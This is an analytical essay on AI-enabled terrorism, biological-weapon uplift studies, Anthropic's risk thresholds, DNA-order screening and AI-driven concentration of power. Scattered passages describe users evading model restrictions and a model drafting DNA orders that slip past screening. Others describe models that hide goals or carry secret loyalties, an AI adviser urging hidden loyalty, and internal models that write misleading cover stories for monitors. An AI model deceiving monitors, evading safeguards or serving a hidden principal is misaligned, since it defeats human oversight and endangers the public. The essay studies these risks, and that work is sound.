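In a pre-mortem, planners imagine that something has already gone wrong and work out how it happened. In October 2026, Harvard's Belfer Center published *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, whose authors include Stephen Casper, Max Kamachee, Jordi Weinstock and Juelich. The paper uses current evidence to examine how specific mistakes by developers, distributors and governments at different stages of a model's life could contribute to a major cyber, biological or chemical attack. It also outlines two hypothetical scenarios and makes nine falsifiable predictions about how the first such attack may occur.

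Dividing the blame this way is sensible because each party controls something the others don't. A developer decides what a model refuses, and many models still refuse less when a user claims to be doing research. Distributors matter because they carry so many models. On 26 May 2026, CSIS counted 368,944 text-generation models on Hugging Face, and it says independent developers have had little incentive to add safeguards. Fishman adds that companies hosting open-weight models are less practised at monitoring than the leading labs. CSIS warns governments against putting too much confidence in the existing treaties on chemical and biological weapons.

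Nobody can score predictions about how an attack will happen until there is one. Even then, people would have to agree that AI had enabled it, and the Delhi charge sheet suggests how hard that could be. A shooting planned with a chatbot would not test the Belfer Center's predictions because it falls outside their scope, as do Boko Haram's raids, although Juelich documented them herself. A destructive cyberattack by terrorists would be an unusually clear test because none has ever been confirmed, with or without AI.

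### Measuring "more chaos"

The prediction that AI will bring "more chaos" could mean more attempted attacks, a higher success rate, or more deaths per successful attack. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) splits the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism into these three parts and examines whether wars outside the great powers would increase it, partly by spreading AI capabilities. The paper expresses more confidence that the success rate would rise than that the other two would. These are expert judgements, not measurements. The same three-part split also works for ordinary attacks.

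It also explains how gradual gains could add up to serious harm. In a hypothetical country, 100 people attempt attacks each year, 30% of them succeed, and each success kills three people, causing 90 deaths. If AI raises each of the three figures by a fifth, deaths rise by 73% to about 156, although none of the changes would look dramatic on its own.

Official statistics might not reveal even a large change in the rate of attacks. The UK's Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation recorded only two completed attacks for 2023, in Hartlepool and Cheltenham. If attacks happen independently and the underlying rate doubled from two a year to four, there would still be a 24% chance of two or fewer in the next year. If the rate stayed at two, about one year in seven would have four or more by chance.

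Figures for larger regions are steadier, but they change for many reasons. The EU had 98 completed attacks in 2023, a significant rise on 2022, according to Euro Security's *New report*. AI probably did not cause the rise, since Islamic State supporters were only starting to experiment with generated pictures at the time. Other trends could also hide an effect of AI. Semafor's *Experts warn of new terrorism threats from AI, drones* (2026) reports analysts' view that the jihadi movement is fractured and could not carry out an attack as sophisticated as those of September 11. Deaths could fall for that reason even if AI made each remaining attacker more dangerous.

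No one has detected a rise in violence that can be confidently attributed to AI, but the available counts are too crude to rule one out. Details of individual cases would be more useful than totals. Police could record how long each plot took from the first search to the attempt, whether the device worked, and what the attacker asked a chatbot after something went wrong. If AI is helping attackers, bombs should fail less often and novices should need less time to prepare. Both changes could show up years before any rise in deaths.

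## Biological weapons

Unlike most weapons, a contagious agent can keep killing well after an attack because it spreads from person to person. The number of deaths may therefore depend little on how much of the agent the attacker made or how many people helped. This is why arguments about AI and mass death so often focus on biology. Amodei worries about biology more than any other area, and he thinks a major attack could kill millions.

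If each infected person infects two others within a week, one case leads to about 1,000 new cases a week after ten weeks and about a million a week after twenty. At that rate, a government that reacts four weeks late faces an outbreak 16 times as large. To make the outbreak shrink with a perfect vaccine, the government has to vaccinate more than 1 − 1/R of the population, where R is the number of people each case infects when nobody is immune. That is over half the population if R is 2, and over three-quarters if R is 4.

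Amodei sees an asymmetry between attack and defence, because the agent spreads on its own while defenders have to organise detection, vaccination and treatment for huge numbers of people very quickly. A vaccine needs factories, clinics and a willing public, so it can't reach everyone overnight as a software repair can. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that it was hard to envision AI-assisted countermeasures outweighing AI-assisted risks in this field, unlike in computer security. Defenders also have few biological attacks to learn from, and the first serious one could be the worst, whereas computer security teams learn from hackers' attacks every day.

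### Four barriers

An attacker has to know what to do, have the laboratory skill to do it, get the materials, and release the pathogen so that it infects people.

| Barrier | How AI could lower it | What limits the help |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Explain the science and pull scattered findings together | Some important steps are not widely known, and beginners may not notice a model's mistakes |
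| Hands-on skill | Help to find out what went wrong, as technical support would | People learn much of it by watching and practising |
| Materials | Help to work out what the project needs | A chatbot can't supply anything, and sellers may check their customers |
| Release | Help with planning and logistics | According to Amodei, spreading an agent as widely as possible would still take very high skill |

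Failure at any one barrier ends the attempt. If an attacker had a one-in-ten chance of getting past each of the four barriers, and the chances were independent, one attempt in 10,000 would succeed. An AI system that removed the knowledge barrier would raise that to one in 1,000. In this invented example, AI could make an attempt ten times more likely to succeed, though the typical attacker would still fail.

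Amodei says that progress in molecular biology has already made materials much easier to get, without any help from AI. If so, safety now depends more on potential attackers lacking knowledge and skill, the two barriers that AI can most easily lower.

### Aum Shinrikyo

Successful biological attacks are extremely rare, partly because few people have both the motive and the skill, as Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* points out. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult behind the 1995 sarin attack, is the best historical test of what a group can do once it has the motive and can hire experts.

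The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had thousands of followers, its own laboratories, trained scientists and a lot of money. It worked on biological weapons for several years, and in 1993 it released what it believed to be anthrax in Tokyo. Investigators have never linked a death to the release, and scientists who later examined a sample found a harmless strain. The cult had much more success with chemical weapons, but sarin, the nerve agent it used, doesn't spread from one victim to the next.

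Aum Shinrikyo's failure with anthrax is good evidence that money and determination are not enough, but weaker evidence that a similar group would fail today. Seiichi Endo, who led the work, was a virologist, and anthrax is a bacterium. A knowledgeable adviser might have caught some of the mistakes. Bruce Ivins, if he was behind the 2001 anthrax letters that killed five people, did not need a group or a lot of money because he had the right training and worked in the right laboratory. Amodei thinks even attackers like these could not have made or obtained a contagious agent.

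An AI adviser might not have helped Aum succeed either. The experts who tested one of Anthropic's models for the February report said it flattered its users and was overconfident. A cult that depended on obedience would probably have struggled to get honest criticism from such a model.

### The trial with 153 novices

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI helps beginners in a laboratory. They recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, none with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. After giving everyone four hours of training in how to use AI, they randomly assigned 77 participants to a group with AI and the internet and 76 to a group with the internet only. The AI group could use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters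 that normally block dangerous biology.

The participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, in 39 four-hour sessions. They had goals but no instructions, and had to choose supplies from a list that included irrelevant items. Three of the five tasks formed the core of the trial: keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. Together, these tasks served as a proxy for making a virus from its known genetic sequence. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

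The main outcome, which Hong and colleagues registered in advance, was completing all three core tasks. The P value in the table is the probability of a result at least this favourable to AI if AI made no difference.

| Outcome | AI and internet | Internet only | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 0.759 |
| Kept cells alive, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% | 0.059 |
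| Kept cells alive, participants who attended at least 35 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% | 0.025 |

AI did not measurably help beginners to finish, but with only nine finishers the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Specialists and expert forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. All of these rates were too high. With so few successes, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks, and about a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

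The secondary results lean towards a modest benefit. The AI group succeeded at keeping cells alive about six days sooner on average. Hong and colleagues also tracked 22 smaller steps, and a larger share of the AI group reached 21 of them. After the trial, they pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean that AI lowers the chance of success, to 2.62. That range is compatible with AI being a useful assistant, but not with it making most beginners competent virologists.

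Both the AI group and the group without AI named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Between the second week and the eighth, people in the AI group lost some confidence in AI, while people without it became more confident that it would have helped them. People who used AI more did no better at keeping cells alive. On the DNA task, the AI group placed its first orders sooner but was no more likely to order the right things, because the models often suggested wrong sequences and supplies. An expert might have spotted those errors.

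The trial was easier than a real attack in some ways and harder in others. The participants had a laboratory, supplies and a legitimate reason to be there, and they never had to join the tasks into one project. But they could not work in teams or study at home, and they had only 156 hours, or about four working weeks, while a patient attacker could take a year.

### What the trial says about the models of late 2026

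The trial's results for the internet-only group are still current because they don't depend on any AI model. In that group, roughly one novice in 15 finished the core tasks when given a laboratory and supplies. Novices would still need practice even with a better model, because it can't do the pipetting for them.

The results for the AI group are out of date. Newer models make mistakes such as wrong DNA sequences less often, and Hong and colleagues point to specialised biology systems that had already cut such errors by the time the study was published. People have also had another year to get used to working with AI. The upper limit of 2.62 applies to mid-2025 models used by people with four hours of training, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst case.

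Exam scores don't show how much current models help beginners in the laboratory. On a test of practical virology questions that includes images, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58 in September 2026, while human experts averaged 0.22. But the best models were already outscoring experts on tests of this kind in mid-2025, and most of the novices who used them in the laboratory still failed. The only good way to measure how much current models help is to repeat the trial with them and with more people.

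### How the companies measure uplift

Amodei stated, also based on measurements from mid-2025, that models were perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success. This is mostly consistent with Hong's trial, since a doubling falls inside the trial's plausible range and a tripling just outside it. More importantly, the two kinds of measurement use different definitions of success.

*How to solve AI biosecurity* reports that in Anthropic's May 2025 trials on acquiring biological weapons, Claude Opus 4 improved people's performance by a factor of 2.53. That is probably one of the results Amodei had in mind. In that sort of trial, participants write a plan and experts grade it. The score leaves out hands-on skill, where most of Hong's novices got stuck, so people who write a much better plan may still be unable to carry it out.

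Company tests are also smaller and less independent. Earlier studies of hands-on laboratory work involved at most ten people, according to Hong and colleagues. A company that tests its own model usually picks the task, sets the pass mark and decides what to publish. One of the two funders of Hong's trial was the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, but the funders had no authority over the design, and the people analysing the results could not see who had used AI.

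The companies' one advantage is speed. Anthropic can publish its tests on the day it releases a model. Hong's trial came out six months after the last session, and by then newer models had replaced the ones it tested.

### The thresholds developers apply

Anthropic uses two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a known weapon and use it to catastrophic effect. It reaches the higher one, CB-2, if it can replace the rare specialists that a well-resourced team would need to develop a new weapon.

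In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic treats the model as having reached the lower threshold but not the higher. Treating a model this way is a precaution and doesn't show that an undergraduate can now build a weapon. Anthropic first switched on stronger protections for Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training. Opus 4 was among the models that Hong's novices used, and few of them got to the end.

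The precaution includes filters, limits on who can be exempted from them, and rewards for people who report jailbreaks. But Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that the biological filters were missing from one channel for 11 months. OpenAI moved in the same direction as Anthropic, and by April 2025 it had reversed an earlier, more relaxed assessment and concluded that its models were approaching its own "high" risk level.

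The higher threshold concerns weapons that nobody has made before, which could do far more damage than Covid-19 did. In its February report, Anthropic considers this outcome highly unlikely, because a capable group would have to try to make such a weapon, succeed and then release it. Amodei's most extreme example is "mirror life", organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary living things. Mirror organisms might be indigestible to everything alive today, and in the worst case they could crowd out all other life. In 2024 a group of scientists judged that mirror bacteria could plausibly exist within one to a few decades. Amodei thinks only AI far more capable than the models of January 2026 could bring that date much closer.

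Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes in detail how the company tests for the higher threshold. Outside experts worked with the model on attack scenarios and rated its help on a scale from 0 (no better than a textbook or a simple web search) to 4 (the insight of a world-leading expert). The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning that the model saves an expert time and fills gaps in neighbouring fields. Endo, a virologist working with bacteria, had roughly that kind of gap. Two of the three chemists rated the model about as highly as a knowledgeable specialist, and the third gave it 0. The scores are rough because there were few judges and they disagreed widely.

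In another exercise, five biologists with doctorates, each paired with somebody skilled at using AI, had 16 hours to plan how to defend a crop against an imaginary engineered disease. Two of the teams had a specialist in plant disease. The graders could not reliably tell the specialists' plans from the others, and the best team without a specialist beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. That comes uncomfortably close to replacing scarce expertise, although the task was defensive and the teams only produced plans.

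Anthropic nevertheless concluded that Mythos 5.1 fell short. The model rarely produced new ideas, judged strategy poorly, was overconfident, and made mistakes that only an expert would catch. Its answers dismissed practical obstacles until somebody challenged them. Several of these faults also appear in the February report on Claude Opus 4.6. In one trial, experts used Opus 4.6 to write procedures for reconstructing a difficult virus, and these averaged 5.6 critical failures. Anthropic had decided beforehand that 1.8 or more would rule out serious danger.

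Outsiders have mostly accepted Anthropic's conclusion but criticised its method. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* agrees that the model probably falls below the higher threshold, but objects that the decision depends on the subjective ratings of perhaps fewer than ten experts. It also objects that Anthropic disclosed no independent check of its biological assessment, although the company had given outside testers access for other risks. In one automated test, the human competitors may have had two to ten times the model's resources, so the model's score could understate what it can do.

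Anthropic has also narrowed the threshold. In February it covered any model that could significantly help a threat actor, such as a team with expert members, to develop a new weapon. By August it covered only models that can substitute for scarce experts, a change that Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) criticises in *Anthropic Risk Report*. A model that let existing specialists work five times as fast might have crossed the old threshold but would not necessarily cross the new one.

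In November 2026 Anthropic judged that a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not crossed the higher threshold either. Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in capability in advance. His doubt is reasonable, because the argument for safety depends on weaknesses like poor judgement and a lack of new ideas, and nobody knows how to predict when a model will lose them. If one training run removed two or three of these weaknesses at once, the tests might well detect the change, but only after the model existed. The company would then have to contain a model more dangerous than it had expected.

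### Scientists who may or may not mean harm

The people best able to misuse a model in biology look just like its best customers. In September 2026, Anthropic described five cases in which scientists had used Claude for research that could support biological weapons, including work on dangerous viruses and toxins. *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* (McPhillips, 2026) reports that the users had evaded regional restrictions and disguised the purpose of their work. Over 30 days, the company counted about 35 distinct research efforts that caused it some concern.

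Anthropic couldn't tell whether anyone intended harm. One user wanted help with a grant application for research into making a virus spread more easily, and a secret weapons project would be unlikely to start by applying for one. Disguising the purpose of the work is more suspicious, though a scientist tired of an overcautious filter might do that too. Filters strict enough to stop all of these people would also block a lot of medical research. Anthropic wrote in February that it wasn't clear whether any way of making the risk from new weapons very low would be worth that loss.

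### Screening orders for DNA

AI can't supply materials, so an obvious way to stop an attacker is through the companies that do. Gene-synthesis providers make DNA to order, and many compare each order with a list of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is.

Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) tested those checks in 2023 by placing lightly disguised orders for fragments of the virus that caused the 1918 influenza pandemic. DC Journal reports that 36 of 38 providers shipped multiple fragments, including 12 of the 13 that belonged to an industry consortium for safe gene synthesis. Only one company noticed the danger and asked for proof of biosafety approval. Kevin Esvelt, whose laboratory ran the test, argues in *It shouldn’t be easy to buy synthetic DNA fragments* that such orders should be extremely hard to place without authorisation.

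Making a virus from purchased DNA is still difficult. Hong's novices had the right DNA fragments among their supplies from the start, and few of them completed the work. But the test does show that one barrier outside AI, the difficulty of buying the DNA, was very weak, which matters more if models are lowering the others.

The result is also three years old. It describes practices in October 2023, according to the researchers, quoted by UNMC, the University of Nebraska's medical centre. That month the US health department published ASPR's *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers and Users of Synthetic Nucleic Acids* (2023), which set baseline standards for the industry, so providers had had no time to respond. Some have probably tightened their checks since.

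Guidance is voluntary, though, and screening fails if 37 providers refuse an attacker's order but one fills it. Amodei pointed out in January 2026 that no federal rule required American providers to screen orders, and he supports making screening mandatory. That September, in *Anthropic report* (2026), the physician Céline Gounder still listed DNA screening among the gaps in American rules. Cost is a weak reason not to screen, because free software can already screen orders automatically while keeping customers' trade secrets private.

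AI may make it harder to screen DNA orders. Anthropic tests whether its models can design orders that pass a provider's checks and would also work biologically. Mythos 5.1 could often get past some of the checks, but it met every criterion for only one of ten pathogens. Anthropic doubts that the test is very informative about real life and plans to drop it. Screening will still have to improve along with the models.

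### Detection, vaccines and clean air

If prevention fails, the outcome depends on how soon people notice the outbreak and how much they can do about it. In the hypothetical outbreak that doubles every week, noticing it three weeks earlier means one-eighth as many cases. Amodei wants more monitoring for that reason, along with faster vaccines, better protective equipment and research into cleaning the air.

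Vaccines show why AI may help defenders less than hoped. Moderna designed its Covid-19 vaccine within days in January 2020, but American regulators did not authorise it until December. Trials, manufacturing and regulation caused most of the delay, and health services then had to vaccinate hundreds of millions of people. Using AI to cut the design time to an hour would have saved almost no time overall. AI might save much more time by predicting which candidates will fail in trials, or by helping factories switch products.

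Cleaner indoor air can protect people before anybody knows there has been an attack. Filters remove particles from the air and far-UVC lamps disinfect it with ultraviolet light, and both work without anyone having to identify the agent. If each case would otherwise infect two people, and clean air prevented slightly more than half of those infections, the outbreak would die out without a vaccine. That would be hard to achieve, because people also infect each other at home and at close range, but even a smaller reduction would slow the spread and allow more time to respond.

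Amodei expects defence to stay behind attack for now, and he relies mainly on preventing attacks. He is probably right about vaccines and treatment, which inherently start late. But governments can install air-cleaning equipment and stockpile good masks years ahead, and these don't become less effective when the attacker has a better chatbot. Paying for them in thousands of schools, offices and stations is difficult when an attack may never come, though the same equipment would also prevent a good deal of ordinary flu.

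## How private ownership of AI could concentrate power

One person could use a contagious disease to kill on a huge scale with hardly any help, but taking over a country has always required many helpers. Davidson and colleagues point out that even dictators depend on soldiers, officials and workers, who may refuse to cooperate. Amodei thinks this limits how repressive today's autocracies can be, because there are things most people won't do.

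The check often fails. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, and a few battalions have sometimes been enough when the rest of the army stayed out of it. Established democracies have rarely had coups, partly because soldiers there expect other soldiers to stay loyal to democratic institutions, and an officer who expects to act alone has little reason to start a coup.

Company heads face a milder version of the same check. A company head who wanted to hide a backdoor in the company's product would need programmers to write it, and any of them could resign and tell a newspaper. If AI systems did the programming, the company head wouldn't have to tell anyone.

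### Three routes to a coup

Davidson and colleagues describe three ways in which AI that outperforms top human experts could remove the need for human helpers.

A leader could replace staff with an AI workforce loyal only to the leader, where "loyalty" means whose instructions a system puts first. In one example, a company replaces its senior engineers with a system that follows any legal instruction. Some engineers want it to follow ethical limits too, but managers argue that these would hurt productivity. Without those limits, the system will help tamper with the next model if someone asks, because doing so may be legal. Similarly, a president could make a reasonable-sounding demand for military robots that obey the commander-in-chief. If the president then gave an illegal order, it would be unclear whether the robots should obey it unless someone had specified whether the law or the president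 comes first.

Good rules for such systems are hard to write. A court and a president may disagree about what is legal, and a robot may not have enough information to judge. Weapons that refuse orders too readily are useless in a war, so generals will resist strict rules for reasons unrelated to coups.

The loyalty could also be secret. A system might pass every test as a law-abiding assistant and still work for one person. Researchers have already built simple models that hide a goal until they can act on it. In April 2025, building a secret loyalty into a prominent model would have taken a lot of technical work, and coworkers would probably have noticed. Davidson and colleagues expect it to get easier once AI does the development work. A chief executive could then have each generation of models tamper with the next, until a military deployed a tampered model. Auditors might miss the tampering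 because their own AI is weaker than the company's, or because the company doesn't let them see its training data.

A few people could keep the best AI for themselves. Davidson and colleagues estimate that by 2030 a company could afford to run millions or even billions of copies of a system as efficient as a human brain, working around the clock. Whoever had sole use of them could plan political campaigns, break into military computers or design new weapons without any human staff.

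| Route | What a company owner could do alone | What the owner would need from a state |
|---|---|---|
| AI workforce loyal to one leader | Replace the company's own employees | Authority over an army or civil service that has replaced its people with AI |
| Hidden loyalties | Build them into models that the company sells | An army or government that uses those models widely |
| Exclusive access | Keep the strongest models and use them to plan, hack and design weapons | Possibly nothing, though hacking an army's weapons only works if the army has automated them |

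A president commands an army but usually has no AI models, and could get them from a private owner through an ordinary defence contract or a government takeover of the research. Either route could also give the owner, who has no army, access to one.

### Two stories about seizing power

Davidson and colleagues combine all three routes in a story set in 2030. The US government puts frontier AI development under a single authority, Project Prometheus, and appoints Dr Nathan Reeves to lead it. Reeves gradually replaces the human researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. He comes to fear that the Pentagon will turn the technology into weapons, and his private AI adviser suggests making all future systems secretly loyal to him.

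Outside testers find nothing, because the project is so far ahead of everyone else. The US military then deploys drones, tanks and communication networks that all carry the hidden loyalty. When the President tries to escalate a conflict with a foreign power, Reeves orders robots to surround the White House and declares himself head of state.

Reeves works for the government, so his story is only partly about private ownership. In a second story, a private company automates its own research and then the rest of its jobs, raises trillions of dollars, and builds factories and general-purpose robots. The government tries to break it up as a monopoly, and the chief executive orders the robots to make an army of tiny drones, which neutralise key military and government officials. The chief executive doesn't need the army to buy the company's systems, as Reeves did, but does need enough factories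 to arm a private force before anyone can stop it.

Several things have to go wrong in either story, but one of them can make the others more likely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the Reeves story needs three conditions, each with a one-in-two chance: a project fully automates AI research, testers can't find hidden loyalties, and the army depends on one supplier. If the conditions were independent, all three would hold one time in eight. But a project that automates its research would probably pull ahead of both the testers and the other suppliers. If that raised the chance of each of the other two conditions to four in five, all three would hold about one time in three.

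This is why Davidson and colleagues worry about how the routes reinforce each other. It also means that one good defence can reduce the total risk a lot. An army that insisted on several independent suppliers might cut its chance of depending on a single supplier to 10%, which would bring the total down to 4%.

### Gaining power without a coup

Ordinary business could also give private owners power that nobody can check. Amodei argues that voters have leverage partly because the economy can't run without them. If AI did most of the work, that leverage would shrink, and a small group could effectively control policy with its money. Davidson and colleagues compare this to oil states, whose governments can neglect their citizens because they don't depend on taxing them.

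John D. Rockefeller's fortune amounted to about 2% of US economic output, a share that would be worth roughly $600 billion today. Amodei noted in January 2026 that Elon Musk already had about $700 billion, before most of AI's economic effects had arrived. Amodei can imagine AI companies, chipmakers and related firms earning about $3 trillion a year, with personal fortunes well into the trillions.

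Money also buys the computing power to train better models, which earn more money. By April 2025, only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had produced a top-scoring model on a test of graduate-level science, and the same three companies make the strongest publicly available models today.

Very few newcomers could make computing commitments close to the size of Anthropic's. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company sold shares to the public in November 2026 and expects to keep about $117 billion from the offering and a private sale alongside it. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports that its filing disclosed $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts its computing commitments at roughly $800 billion.

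The same figures show how much Anthropic depends on other companies. Google and Broadcom both supply Anthropic and own shares in it. Google bought about $10 billion worth and Broadcom about $1 billion. Broadcom also offers to finance some of the payments for its own equipment, and Google sells competing models. A company that rents computers on this scale could lose them if its revenue fell short, so its suppliers hold some of the power that Anthropic seems to have.

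AI companies may also gain influence over their users. Amodei warns that they could use their products to "brainwash" huge numbers of people. Nobody has shown that current chatbots can do this. A slight bias seems more feasible, for instance in how a chatbot describes a proposal to regulate its maker. Outsiders can test for bias by asking a chatbot the same questions many times, but this works less well when the chatbot remembers each user and adapts its answers.

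*OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (Stan, 2026) reports that the two AI companies spent a record $3.17 million on federal lobbying in the second quarter of 2026. Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter, the most of any big technology company, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026).

Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million that AI developers and a few wealthy individuals gave to political groups before the midterm elections, about 57 times what OpenAI and Anthropic together spent on lobbying in their record quarter. The centre, which campaigns for tighter rules on political money, thinks the AI industry is copying what cryptocurrency firms did earlier. The donors may not all have wanted the same laws, and some may have spent money to defeat each other's candidates.

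### Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the bill's terms and the criticism that followed. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied on social media, and *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) answers him point by point.

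| Proposal | Criticism | Anthropic's response |
|---|---|---|
| The Commerce Department must persuade a federal court before it can block a model | A dangerous model could stay in use while lawyers argue | A court should act quickly in an emergency, but such a large power needs protection against abuse |
| The risk must be foreseeable and imminent, and involve over $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured | The threshold is too high | It comes from California law, and it is probably time to reconsider it |
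| Evaluators register with the department, and the companies they check may pay them | Without licensing, evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and easiest checks | States should keep a role in setting standards for evaluators |
| Federal law overrides some state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting | The federal rules are too weak to justify this | The wording was "not precise enough", and the company will rewrite it |

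Cimino described the draft as a translation of ideas that Anthropic had promoted for months, and said it didn't include everything the company wanted. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, thinks the draft reads as if business interests had won, and argues that it could make blocking a dangerous model legally harder than it is now.

Anthropic has an obvious interest in the question because the government had two of its models suspended in June, and it has a reasonable complaint about how that happened. Mowshowitz is scathing about the draft but calls the June suspension "terrible" and "ad hoc". He wants the government to have a formal power to suspend a model before arguing the case in court.

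The draft would do little about owners who misuse their own models. It counts a risk only if it comes from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's controls. A model that obeyed its owner perfectly while helping the owner gain power wouldn't qualify, unless the owner used it for hacking or biological weapons. But a court hearing would make it harder for a president to shut down a company out of spite or force it to obey. That protection also has some value, because Davidson and colleagues count heads of state among the most likely plotters.

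The episode gives a mixed picture of the company's influence. Anthropic privately put a whole bill before lawmakers, but within four days of the leak it promised to change the bill. Newsquawk (2026), citing the Washington outlet Punchbowl, stated that disagreements with Anthropic had put on hold a bill that three senators were close to proposing. If so, the company could delay a law without persuading the public. The reason for the disagreement matters, though, since a company might equally hold out for a stronger bill.

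### Models that stay inside the company

A company can also gain power by not selling its best model. According to Mills, some people think the top companies could avoid the danger of releasing the most capable AI by keeping it in-house. The companies could still offer outsiders products for business, science and mathematics. Researchers and employees with direct knowledge of the risks told Mills they feared that executives would choose profit over safety. Several employees thought executives no longer appreciated how serious the dangers were.

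A company seeking profit may still hold back its best model, because an unreleased model can earn money indirectly by helping to build the next one. Mowshowitz interprets the share filing to mean that Anthropic's core business plan depends on AI that improves AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. Davidson and colleagues consider automated AI research dangerous because the first company to achieve it could leave everyone else behind, which is also why investors may like it.

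Davidson and colleagues expect access to powerful models to shrink within AI companies. Engineers need these models to do their jobs today, so many people know what the models can do. Once AI does the engineering, a company could limit access to a few senior people, and a chief executive might demand an unmonitored version, arguing that monitoring slows the work. Davidson and colleagues wrote in April 2025 that no rule required companies to disclose publicly what their internal models could do. California has since required large developers to send state officials summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but officials learn only what the company itself has assessed.

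According to Mills's sources, some internal models have hidden their reasoning or written a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them. The researchers see this as a control problem, but it could also make secret loyalties harder to find, because an auditor who relies on a model's written reasoning would see the same cover story.

Mills describes a gap between the models that Anthropic and OpenAI can use and those that everybody else can use. Nobody outside the companies knows how large the gap is. There is no public evidence that anyone at either company plans to seize power.

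### Where Amodei ranks the companies

Amodei worries about AI as a tool for seizing power "likely substantially more" than about individuals and small groups who use it to destroy. He ranks four kinds of actor by how severe a danger they pose:

1. The Chinese Communist Party, because China combines strong AI with an autocratic government and a high-tech surveillance state.
2. Democracies with competitive AI, which need it for defence but could turn it against their own people. AI tools take so few people to operate that a government might get around the usual safeguards.
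3. Non-democratic countries with large data centres, whose governments could seize the computers but mostly can't develop leading models themselves.
4. AI companies.

Amodei bases the order on access to AI, existing political power and any history of repression. Companies would come first on access alone, since the US government and most others get their best models from them. He puts companies last because much of what they would need to do would be illegal or at least highly suspicious. That is a fair reason, but he runs one of these companies and is likely to see foreign governments' faults more clearly than his own industry's.

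Davidson and colleagues name leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the biggest sources of risk, and they consider AI project leaders the greatest danger for secret loyalties. Unlike Amodei, they don't rank company leaders last. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because Amodei is mostly ranking who could build a lasting autocracy, while Davidson and colleagues are asking who could carry out a coup. A company head with hidden control of an army's weapons might be very dangerous for a short time without knowing how to run a country.

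### Armies, rivals, employees and governments

A company would struggle to seize power today because it has no army and few people would accept it as their government. Soldiers still do most of the fighting, and police could easily stop a chief executive who announced a takeover. In the future, a company might gain control of an existing army by supplying its weapons, or build its own with automated factories. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to run and could cost less than $1 an hour once factories make them in large numbers.

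A ruler who does not need willing soldiers or workers has less need for legitimacy, which depends partly on public trust. But factories, robots and large weapons contracts are hard to hide from a government that looks for them, so this objection should stay strong as long as governments do.

The leading companies also have rivals close behind them, who could expose a plot or help to resist it. Davidson and colleagues answer that a short lead could become a large one. If AI research suddenly becomes ten times as fast, a company with a three-month lead makes what would have been 30 months of progress before its rival speeds up too. The leader might also buy up chips, sabotage competitors or lobby for restrictions on them.

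However, nobody knows whether automated research would speed things up that much, or whether the rival would automate its own research a few weeks later. Rivals would also have to know that something was wrong, and they wouldn't detect hidden loyalties just by having an equally good model. Competition would protect an army much more if the army used a rival's model to check its supplier's work.

Some employees also object. In September 2026, a resigning Anthropic researcher warned that AI's developers sincerely think it "could kill us all" before the decade is over. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reports that such warnings jolted some lawmakers. Others took their worries to Mills.

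But employees don't always side with those trying to restrain the boss. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and Altman returned within five days. Employees who own shares also have a financial reason not to cause a scandal. Employees have influence for now because the company can't work without them, but replacing most researchers with AI would take that influence away and leave far fewer people who could notice a plot.

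States can intervene, as the US government did when it had Fable 5 and Mythos 5 suspended. But those models had outside users, and officials knew what they were trying to stop. An internal model might cause harm before anyone in government had heard of it. A government must also want to intervene. Amodei points out that data centres already account for a substantial part of US economic growth, which ties politicians' interests to those of the companies.

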